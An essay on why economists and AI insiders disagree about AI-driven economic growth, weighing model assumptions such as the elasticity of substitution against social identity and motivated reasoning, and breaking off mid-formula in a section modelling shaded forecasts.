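# How social identity and motivated reasoning shape disagreement among forecasters of transformative AI

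## Who disagrees about transformative AI, and by how much?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Economists as well as AI researchers now use the term. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), for example, reviews what growth theory implies about such a change. Many people who work on AI expect it to raise economic growth to unprecedented rates, while most economists expect a modest gain. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, saw "no sign of convergence" between the camps. A year later, Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) described its writer still having the same debate with the same arguments.

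People on each side have sometimes attributed the other side's forecasts to the kind of people who make them. Two ideas from psychology make that suspicion more specific. Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group, and a forecaster might lean towards whatever the group expects. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a wanted conclusion rather than an accurate one. A researcher with shares in an AI company has an obvious reason to want a particular conclusion, and an economist whose colleagues would laugh at a forecast of 20% growth may have one too.

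### The published forecasts

Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth between 2025 and 2035. Cunningham, himself an economist, sorted the forecasters into "AI insiders" (people who work at AI companies or in the research and policy circles around them) and "economists and institutionalists". Most estimates from the economists and institutions are between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points, while most from the AI insiders are between 3 and 30.

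Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, gives the lowest estimate. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the annual gain at 0.15%. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate 0.2% for Europe, the OECD estimates 0.4% to 1.3% for the rich countries most exposed to AI, and Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5%.

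At the high end, the GATE model from the research organisation Epoch AI yields growth in world output of 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), by two economists who doubt such numbers, gives further examples. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30% a year and more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas translate as growth of 100% a year.

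A few people disagree with most of their own camp. The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek estimate 2.8 percentage points a year, because they add a lasting boost to innovation on top of a one-off gain in productivity. In a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, if AI automates all work within 20 years. Among the insiders, the exception is Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI. He expects US growth to continue at its long-run rate of about 2% a year, with AI's contribution included.

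The collection mixes quantities that aren't quite comparable. Acemoglu's figure is for productivity, GATE's is for gross world product, and the IMF's covers only Europe. Some entries are beliefs, while others are model results that depend on certain assumptions. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he does not expect growth to average 30% in the United States over the next ten years, and Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from one of three scenarios. The collection also leaves out people who never published a number, which probably widens the gap, since forecasters with unremarkable views have less reason to write them up. Cunningham recorded affiliations and forecasts but not motives, so the gap between his two camps is as compatible with differences in what they know as with loyalty or self-interest.

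Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found a much narrower gap when they surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. The wider gap in Cunningham's collection is between people who published figures, many of them prominent, so Amodei's forecast can't be taken as typical of AI company employees.

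### What the growth rates amount to

Take an economy that produces 100. At 1% growth a year it produces 110 after ten years, and at 20% it produces 619.

Explosive growth means growth about ten times faster than today's, and writers often put it at 20 to 30% a year. *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, adds that it must last at least a decade. Ten years of growth at 20% add up to roughly 90 years at 2%.

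Anthropic published three scenarios in September 2026 that cover most of the disputed range. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) gives their annual growth rates as 2.4% ("modest"), 5.4% ("substantial") and 15.4% ("extreme"). It compares these with the spread of broadband, which added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the company did not say which scenario it thinks is most likely.

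The table below shows what some of these figures would mean for output over ten years. It assumes growth of 2% a year without AI and treats added productivity as added output. It also assumes that each rate starts immediately and holds for all ten years, which none of the forecasters claims.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth a year | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 122 |
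| Acemoglu | 2.07% | 123 |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 141 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 4.8% | 160 |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | 15.4% | 419 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | 18% | 523 |
| GATE, default settings | 30% | 1,379 |

Korinek's 18% a year is about 250 times Acemoglu's yearly rate, since Acemoglu's 0.71% covers a whole decade. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference because it divides Korinek's yearly rate by Acemoglu's ten-year total, an easy mistake to make.

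Moll and Imas instead recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6%. If growth stayed at 16.6% for another 15 years, people would be a hundred times as rich as today. Moll and Imas suspect that most people who answer in this order will arrive at lower growth rates, and they regard 4–5% as a reasonable baseline that "would already be massive".

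### Timelines, economic effects and catastrophe

People who argue about "AI forecasts" often conflate three disputes that have to be settled separately: when AI will reach given capabilities, how those capabilities would affect the economy, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

Moll and Imas, for instance, call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, but they don't expect it to produce double-digit growth in the next 10–15 years. By contrast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on GATE, said in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, is some three decades away, but they take seriously the possibility that it will lead to explosive growth. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) found that forecasts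 on the public prediction site Metaculus were closer to Moll and Imas's view, with rapid progress in capabilities but fairly flat economic variables. He also found that many people had published forecasts of capabilities with dates attached, but very few had published forecasts of how those capabilities would affect output or wages.

A conditional forecast, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another has happened, can separate disagreement about AI timelines from disagreement about economic effects. In the 2023 Asterisk debate, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people now do. Matt Clancy, an economist, gave 10 to 20%. Both forecasts assume the same automation, so the two men disagree about how the economy would respond. Karger and colleagues also asked experts for conditional forecasts. The experts expected annual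 growth of around 4% if AI comes to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Their disagreement came mostly from different views of the economic effects, not of the pace of AI.

Published estimates often rest on unstated assumptions. As Cunningham complains, Acemoglu's figure and the much higher one from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, about 1% a year, both effectively assume that AI will not improve. Some of the gap between these estimates and a forecast that assumes full automation therefore reflects different assumptions about AI rather than disagreement about economics.

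By contrast, a bet from August 2026 combines the questions of how capable AI will become and how quickly the economy will absorb it. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two partners staked $60,000 that real US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it will not. Both sides break even at those odds if the chance is 20%, so taking the bet suggests that MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. But MacAskill's side could lose because AI stalls or because the economy absorbs very capable AI slowly, and the outcome alone would not show which had happened.

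Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a separate question from how much it will raise output. Someone can expect explosive growth and think it will be safe, or fear a disaster from systems that add little to output. This matters here because researchers who tested whether argument changes minds about AI mostly studied disagreement about catastrophe, and the opponents in their studies were not economists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, largely about threats to humanity's survival, with 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a verified record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The follow-up, with 22 people who disagreed about AI, was also about catastrophe.

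Asterisk reports that the tournament included one question on growth, which asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median AI expert initially put the probability at 25% and the median superforecaster at 5%. That difference is large, but it concerns a far longer period than Cunningham's, and superforecasters may not share economists' doubts. The persuasion results are therefore not a direct test of the disagreement between economists and AI insiders.

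Forecasts like 25% and 5% can also stay far apart when both forecasters reason well, because the forecasters may have started with different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence in question. Suppose the two forecasters take 25% and 5% as their priors and agree that a new piece of evidence is three times as likely if such growth is coming as it is if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first should move from 25% to 50%, and the second from 5% to about 14%.

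### Who counts as an economist or an insider

Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia and also works at the Anthropic Institute, according to a disclosure in Korinek and McKelvey (2026). Charles Jones of Stanford is even harder to classify by affiliation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* he argues that AI could well accelerate growth but that "weak links", the tasks that people still have to do, will slow the acceleration. The title of Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reflects only the cautious half of that argument. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. According to the author's note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the article, the company approached him only when the text was already in proof. A prospective job at Anthropic therefore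 can't explain what he wrote in the article, but anyone coding his next forecast will have to decide whether to count him as an academic or an Anthropic employee.

Economists also disagree with one another. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* asked panels of leading economists whether AI will substantially raise the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the US panel agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, and the European panel was almost the same. These answers depend on what respondents count as "substantial". Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute agreed because he thought it more likely than not that AI would add 0.5% or more to productivity growth, but a technologist could take the same word to mean 15%. Nolan reports that in July 2026 Acemoglu signed a letter about preparing for an economic transformation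 "larger than the Industrial Revolution". His estimate is the lowest in Cunningham's collection, but it covers ten years and roughly today's AI, so it is compatible with the letter.

The expert groups in surveys also combine different kinds of people. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the study by Karger and colleagues included 69 economists, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public, and a group of "AI experts" with 27 people from industry and 25 from policy. Only the industry people have an employer that sells AI. A difference between "AI experts" and economists could come from training, daily contact with the technology, financial interests or social circles, and the group label does not separate these.

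Commentators have offered explanations for the disagreement, but none of them measured anyone's motives. Moll and Imas think that insiders mainly extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, and they list motivated reasoning as another possible reason. Klement on Investing attributes the AI experts' optimism partly to "talking your own book", an investor's phrase for praising what one already owns. According to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Besiroglu told a Stanford audience that economists' doubts come partly from the conservatism of their discipline. Sorting forecasts by profession cannot show whether the groups differ because of their knowledge or their social identity.

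## How much can evidence, theory and starting beliefs explain?

A forecaster can arrive at 1% or 20% without wanting either answer. Economists' models of this question give very different results depending on a few quantities that nobody has measured well, so people who estimate those quantities in good faith can disagree as much as Acemoglu and Amodei do. If those estimates explained the whole gap, we would not need loyalty or self-interest to explain any of it.

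### The case for explosive growth

Workers are the one input that an economy can't manufacture. A company can buy a second machine, but the machine adds little without a second operator, so investment alone soon stops being profitable. AI that does the operator's work would remove that limit. The economy could then spend its output on more machines and more AI to run them, and doubling both would roughly double output. Trammell and Korinek describe this as letting capital "self-replicate".

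"Self-improve" here means that AI also does research. Its discoveries make the next generation of AI better, and a richer economy can pay for more AI researchers. Doubling the inputs then more than doubles output, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. How long the acceleration lasts depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises the version common among people who work on AI and AI safety, in which AI automates most of AI development within a few years, soon far exceeds the most capable humans, and radically changes the world very shortly afterwards.

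Sceptics accept much of the theory. Matt Clancy, who argued against explosive growth in Asterisk's 2023 debate, grants in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that some "pretty mainstream" growth models imply it. Moll and Imas say they can produce a growth explosion by plugging harmless-looking numbers into an extended version of the Solow model, the account of growth through saving and investment that they teach to undergraduates. Epoch's GATE model doesn't require full automation for very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho report, with some surprise, that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though exceeding 30% takes roughly 50 to 70%.

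Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in Asterisk, also appealed to history. Growth today is much faster than it was before the industrial revolution, and farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, so he called an acceleration of this size "something of a historical norm". He added that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. That precedent is weaker, because those countries could copy existing technologies.

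Besiroglu and Erdil later reviewed the arguments on both sides. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, a critic of the review calls such work useful as a thought experiment but methodologically limited. Clancy's side of the debate similarly worried that, because economists build growth models by simplifying the economy they know, a simplification that is harmless at 2% growth may do a lot of harm at 30%.

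### The case against

Acemoglu gets his low estimate of 0.7% over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks affected by the savings on each task. According to MIT Sloan, he started from research suggesting that AI could replace or assist people in nearly 20% of tasks in the US labour market. He judged that companies could do so profitably in only about a quarter of those cases, which leaves 5% of tasks. He based the savings on studies of AI in real workplaces. His total implies that costs on the affected tasks fall by about 14%.

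Changing just one of these numbers doesn't produce explosive growth. If companies could profitably use AI for all of the exposed tasks, the same 14% saving would add only about 2.8% over the decade. A forecaster can get near the insiders' forecasts only by expecting AI that does far more of the work at a small fraction of the cost, and the workplace studies couldn't measure the effects of such AI.

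Moll and Imas do expect very capable AI, so they need different reasons for doubt. They list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI has automated.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
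- AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

A list like this can turn small differences of judgement into a large difference in the forecast. If forecasters treat the five assumptions as independent, someone who gives each a 90% chance should put the chance of all five at 59%, and someone who gives each 60% should put it at 8%. The assumptions probably aren't independent, since fast automation of research would make fast automation elsewhere more likely, but forecasters can also disagree in good faith about how closely they are linked.

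The history of electricity supports the doubt about speed. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, objects that most economic studies of AI cover only supply. They estimate how much more the economy could produce and rarely address what people would want the extra output for.

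### One parameter, two forecasts

The argument about bottlenecks is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that half of all tasks, measured by what the economy spends on them, go to AI, and people keep doing the other half. Let *a* be the amount of the automated tasks that the economy performs, compared with today, and let *h* be the amount of the human ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula combines them:

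output compared with today = (½*a*^ρ + ½*h*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 1 / (½/*a* + ½/*h*). If AI's productivity then grows without limit while people do as much as before, *h* stays at 1, the term ½/*a* shrinks towards zero, and output approaches 1/½, or twice today's level. Similarly, a restaurant with a robot kitchen can cook any number of meals but can serve only as many as its waiters can carry.

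Doubling output takes growth of 7.2% a year over ten years, or 2.8% over twenty-five. The limit is higher if the people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the human half. If they all move and are equally productive there, *h* rises to 2 and output approaches four times today's level. Growth would then be 14.9% a year over ten years, or 5.7% over twenty-five.

If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *a* times the square root of *h*, and there is no ceiling. The table below shows how much depends on σ, assuming that the automated half becomes a hundred times as productive over ten years and that nobody changes jobs.

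| Elasticity (σ) | Output after ten years, starting from 100 | Growth a year | Highest output possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 126 | 2.3% | 126 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 7.1% | 200 |
| 0.8 | 533 | 18.2% | 1,600 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 25.9% | no limit |

Two forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do, and when, could still differ by almost 19 percentage points a year because one uses 0.5 and the other uses 1. The research doesn't rule out either value. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, 2026) use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates range from below one to above one. All these estimates come from economies in which people did most of the work, so they may not apply to one in which AI does half of it.

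The elasticity also determines how people divide their spending. In the example with σ at 0.5, the automated half of the economy falls from 50% of spending to about 1% once it is a hundred times as productive, because its products become cheap. Further productivity gains there hardly affect total output. With σ at 1, the share stays at 50%. This is why Moll and Imas include continued spending in their list. Economists can't yet say how consumers would behave. "We don't have data on consumer demand elasticities", said one guest in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell.

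The ceiling also disappears if AI does every task, which is why growth reaches 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenario. Wages in that scenario fall by about 85%, according to Cunningham, because labour is no longer scarce. So a forecaster who expects AI to eventually do every task has less reason to care about the elasticity than one who expects people to keep doing a few tasks.

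Even without any bias, different choices of elasticity could produce disagreement as wide as that in Cunningham's collection, though none of this shows that they did. Uncertainty about the elasticity would also make bias hard to detect, since a forecaster who wanted a high or low number could pick a defensible elasticity that produces it.

### What the models assume

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 in all three of their scenarios. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely companies adopt it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, how many new tasks it creates for people, and how hard it is for displaced workers to find other jobs.

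In the "modest" scenario described in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4% of tasks across the economy by 2030 and output is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, which is close to Acemoglu's view. Output is 8.3% higher in the "substantial" scenario, which resembles the Goldman Sachs forecast, and 32% higher in the "extreme" one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme case with GATE and with Korinek and Suh's simulations. One model can therefore reproduce most of the published range if the user changes its inputs, and readers can do so in Anthropic's interactive version, *What will our economic future look like?*

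The extreme scenario also shows that bottlenecks don't rule out a burst of rapid growth. Growth reaches 15% a year even though the scenario's elasticity would eventually impose a ceiling on output, because the model stops in 2030. At 15% a year, output doubles in about five years, so an economy whose output can only double can't keep growing at that rate for longer than that. Forecasting 15% growth for a single year therefore requires very different assumptions from forecasting it for decades, though people often state both as "15% growth".

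In all three, AI's effect on research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research down and discoveries take time to accumulate. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly will think this leaves out the most important effect. Korinek and colleagues partly agree. Their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation and can't produce an explosion driven by research, and they call its research effects likely a lower bound. The model also leaves out advances in robots, which is the main reason they don't look beyond 2030.

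Jones, their co-author, had already modelled that feedback with Christopher Tonetti in a 2026 paper on how "weak links" tame a growth explosion. In their model, AI can perform a rising share of all tasks, including having new ideas. They set the model's parameters using several decades of data on past automation, and chose an elasticity even lower than 0.5. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their main results as output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. With other assumptions, growth in the same model passes 20% and heads towards infinity.

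Jones's name is on both a projection of 4% by 2040 and a later scenario of 32% by 2030. The papers' different assumptions are enough to explain the gap. He joined Anthropic between the two papers, but the higher figure isn't evidence that the job, or anything else, changed his mind, because the later paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios and also includes a modest one.

### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

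Economic data can't yet settle which assumptions are right, so someone who expects 2% growth and someone who expects 20% can both feel confirmed by the same statistics. Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly muted so far, as one would expect at the start of either a modest or an extreme change. Almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities improve and spread, and AI Frontiers argues that the main assumptions behind the competing forecasts already yield testable predictions.

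In Asterisk's 2026 article on why the two sides can't agree, the writer describes himself as a sceptic who took part in the magazine's 2023 debate, which identifies him as Clancy. He had watched years of argument change almost nobody's mind, even in studies that paid participants to engage with the other side, and he thinks this is because "our arguments are weak." He argues that people should change their minds only as much as the evidence warrants, and that these arguments don't warrant much. Most of what each side believes therefore comes, in his view, from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

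Clancy's best example is the paper by Jones and Tonetti, which shows that growth could explode under some assumptions and continue as usual under others. An economist could have written the same paper whether or not AI was about to transform the economy, so its existence is only weak evidence either way.

Evidence this weak should change forecasts slowly. Suppose the forecasters who start at 25% and 5% hear an argument that is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to 29% and the second to 6%. The second would need about ten independent arguments of that strength, all pointing the same way, to reach the first's starting point of 25%. Most arguments in this debate aren't independent, because they reuse the same few models and historical cases.

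Clancy admits that his explanation is nearly a tautology, because if a strong argument is one that changes minds, any argument that fails to do so must be weak. He avoids this problem by examining the arguments themselves, and he is persuasive about the growth models. But a reader determined to resist would reject even a strong argument, so we can't tell from the lack of movement which explanation is right. His explanation also leaves open whether the starting beliefs are any good. Weak evidence would be unlikely to move either a person who absorbed a belief from friends or one who worked it out from economic history.

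### Where the two sides part ways in argument

If starting beliefs explain most of the disagreement, it should be possible to identify them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for them in conversations about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include prominent AI optimists and pessimists. They used a group of language models to break each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and the premises behind it. They then sorted the premises into five types: definitions, claims about current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements.

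This gave them 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and used the models to look for premises that couldn't both be true. On existential risk, they examined 9,182 pairs and found a contradiction in 82%. The share was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. Many of the guests who sound like opponents on jobs therefore hold logically compatible conclusions.

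When guests did contradict one another on existential risk or jobs, they mostly disagreed about forecasts or about cause and effect, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the dangers are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Values mattered more in some other pairs. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will concentrate and whether the transition is worth the instability.

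These results fit an explanation without motives but can't confirm it. They also fit the finding of Karger and colleagues that experts differ mainly over the effects of capable AI. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argue as they do, and they note that what people say in public may differ from their private reasoning. Motives could also most easily influence forecasts and causal claims, because nobody can check them yet. A biased guest has much more to gain from a bold claim about 2035 than from misstating today's facts.

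The method may also make the guests look more rational than they were. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated, and the language models filled in these premises by assuming that the guest meant to be coherent. Two human coders checked that the extracted reasoning matched the conversation for a sample of thirty speakers, but they couldn't check whether that reasoning had produced the belief. The study also has no separate category for economic growth, and its closest topic is jobs.

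### History, training and identity

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine the ideas about history behind the forecasts. They take a political theory approach, drawing out the assumptions in influential texts without surveying anyone. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", a looser group who doubt it. In their view, the two groups are separated by three questions that technical knowledge of AI does not answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long run.

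The last of these matters most for growth. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts that humans and machines will merge in the 2040s, accepts that any single technology eventually levels off. But he argues that another always takes over and advances faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Someone who believes this will see a forecast of explosive growth as the continuation of a trend, while someone who thinks each technology contributes and then fades will see it as a break from the past.

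Fisher and Severini trace the accelerating view back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The mathematician Vernor Vinge and others revived the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and it has influenced many people who now work on AI. Adams's failed prediction shows that a smooth curve can make people more confident than they should be, though it doesn't prove his successors wrong.

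An intellectual lineage like this could reflect either evidence or social identity. People may believe in accelerating progress because they found the historical record convincing, or because they joined a community where everybody already believed it. Fisher and Severini can't separate these explanations because they didn't measure how many AI insiders hold these views or when those insiders adopted them. They also define transformationalists by their expectations of AI, so some shared assumptions about technology are to be expected. Korinek's models need only enough automation to produce rapid growth, not a law of accelerating progress.

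Economists also inherit starting beliefs. Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* begins with a graph of output over the last thousand years, which shows that the economy once took centuries to double and now doubles every 20 to 25 years. An economist who instead plots US output per person since 1900 sees growth staying near 2% a year through electrification, cars and computers. Both graphs are accurate, but which one is the better guide to AI is a matter of judgement. People usually make that judgement long before they read a paper about AI.

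Much of an economist's training is plainly evidence, but some of its effect on forecasts may come from identity. Economists learn how slowly factories adopted electricity and how spending shifts towards whatever remains scarce, and a computer scientist who learned the same things from a book ought to lower a forecast just as much. Training also brings colleagues, referees and a sense of what a serious economist would say. If these social influences keep economists' forecasts low, the book won't have the same effect on an outsider, and an economist might give a higher number in private than at a conference. Neither Clancy nor the two studies of reasoning tested for this.

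In statistics, a prior is a probability, but people in AI debates use the word for nearly any view they already held. In the Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise*, a policy researcher defines "AI priors" as a mixture of assumptions, mental models and "values-based opinions". A forecast that starts from such opinions may already reflect what the forecaster wants to be true, and calling them a prior can hide this.

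Acemoglu, Korinek and Jones all trained as economists and work with closely related models of tasks and automation, but they reach different conclusions, so training alone doesn't determine a forecast. Acemoglu and others signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (July 2026), which sixteen Nobel laureates backed. It warned of a transformation on a "vastly shorter timeline" than the industrial revolution, although calling for preparation is not the same as forecasting that the transformation will happen.

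Forecasters who share a workplace can also disagree. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and a colleague from the same research team found that their forecasts differed by factors of two or three on important milestones. Erdil's median for the first US growth above 5% was 30 to 35 years away, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He argued on technical grounds that systems that excel at mathematics and programming still fail at simple tasks that depend on context, and that abilities that evolution took a very long time to produce may be harder to build than they look. The two men had the same employer and access to much the same evidence, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to group membership. However, this is only one pair, and an employer could still shift its staff's average forecast in one direction even if they disagree with each other.

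## How could group loyalty, status or interest change a forecast?

An employer or a profession could change what its members believe, or only what they are willing to say. For example, one economist might come to expect 2% growth after years among sceptics, while another might privately expect 6% but tell a conference 4%. Better arguments might change the first economist's forecast, while the second might only need anonymity to report 6%.

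### How a group can shape belief

The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s. They argued that people sort themselves and others into groups and, because they like to think well of themselves, look for comparisons in which their own group looks better than its rivals. Tajfel had found that schoolboys handing out money favoured their own group even when the groups were supposedly based only on which of two painters the boys preferred.

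Economists and AI insiders have much more in common with their colleagues than those schoolboys had with their fellow group members. Each camp can also compare itself favorably with the other. Economists can think of technologists as people who have never studied productivity, and technologists can think of economists as people who have barely used the latest models. The theory explains why members might defend a forecast that already sets them apart from outsiders, but not which forecast a group will adopt.

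In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) explains how such a wish could affect someone's reasoning. She distinguishes accuracy goals, wanting the right answer, from directional goals, wanting a particular answer. People with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want, and they accept it only if they can build a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. In Kunda's example, a student who wants to expect good grades remembers past successes more easily than failures.

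Kunda argues that people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, but a wide range of growth forecasts can be justified. Forecasters can support a low number by recalling how slowly factories adopted electricity, or a high one by recalling how often sceptics have underestimated AI. They could also pick a published elasticity of substitution that supports the number they want, without lying or ignoring any data.

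Wanting to be accurate helps in some circumstances. Kunda reviews experiments, several of them by Philip Tetlock, in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought more carefully and relied less on first impressions. In Tetlock's experiments, this worked only if people were told they would have to justify their judgements before they saw the information. Most AI forecasters have read about AI for years before anyone offers them a prize for accuracy, so the prize may come too late to change how they took in the evidence. However, this extrapolates a long way from short laboratory tasks.

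Yale law professor Dan Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for motivated reasoning that protects a person's place in a group. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends who find it repellent. People can therefore benefit from assessing the evidence in whatever way keeps those friends. Similarly, an economist's growth forecast for 2035 won't change output that year, but it may affect how colleagues receive the economist's next paper.

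Expertise doesn't necessarily protect forecasters from motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan writes that goals can unconsciously steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found expert scientists favouring the conclusions they hoped for. He also warns that motivated reasoning can lead us to notice it only in people who disagree with us. The review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* lists the preconditions for motivated reasoning among the open questions, so we can't infer from a forecaster's job or shares that their reasoning was motivated.

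### Peers as evidence and peers as an audience

People also move towards their peers for the good reason that their peers may know something. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), distinguished this informational influence, where people treat others' views as evidence, from normative influence, where they conform to what others expect of them. The two usually occur together. Informational influence normally produces a real change of opinion, according to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*. Deutsch and Gerard point out that people under normative influence may say things they don't believe.

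Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students at New York University to match the length of a line to one of three others, an easy task. Each student also learned three other people's answers, and on two-thirds of the trials all three gave the same wrong answer. Over two series of trials, each student had 24 chances to copy a mistake.

In one version, the students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. They copied 5.92 mistakes on average. Other students had the same setup, but the experimenters told them that they were a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students copied 12.47 mistakes on average. Group membership doubled the number of copied mistakes, even though copying a mistake reduced the group's chance of winning. Seven of the 15 students in this version mentioned feeling an obligation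 to the others, and none of the 13 in the comparison version did. The samples are small, and judging a line is very different from forecasting growth.

Students who sat face to face with the others copied 7.08 mistakes on average, but only 2.52 if they had first committed to their own answer by writing it on a signed sheet for the experimenter. A forecaster who has published a number has made a similar commitment, so concern for status can hold people to their old view as well as pull them towards the group's. This may be one reason why years of debate have changed so few minds, though Clancy attributes that to weak arguments.

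Deutsch and Gerard also argued, without testing it, that people have little informational reason to follow others who are as uncertain as they are. Nobody has observed an economy with transformative AI, so an economist who follows other economists on this subject may do so mostly for social reasons. The same is true of insiders who follow other insiders, except where their colleagues have used systems the public hasn't seen.

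### A simple model of a shaded forecast

Suppose a forecaster privately expects growth of *m*, and the forecaster's peers say *c*. Misstating one's belief is uncomfortable, and so is standing apart from one's peers. If each discomfort grows with the square of the distance, and *k* is the weight on standing among peers relative to honesty, the most comfortable report is:

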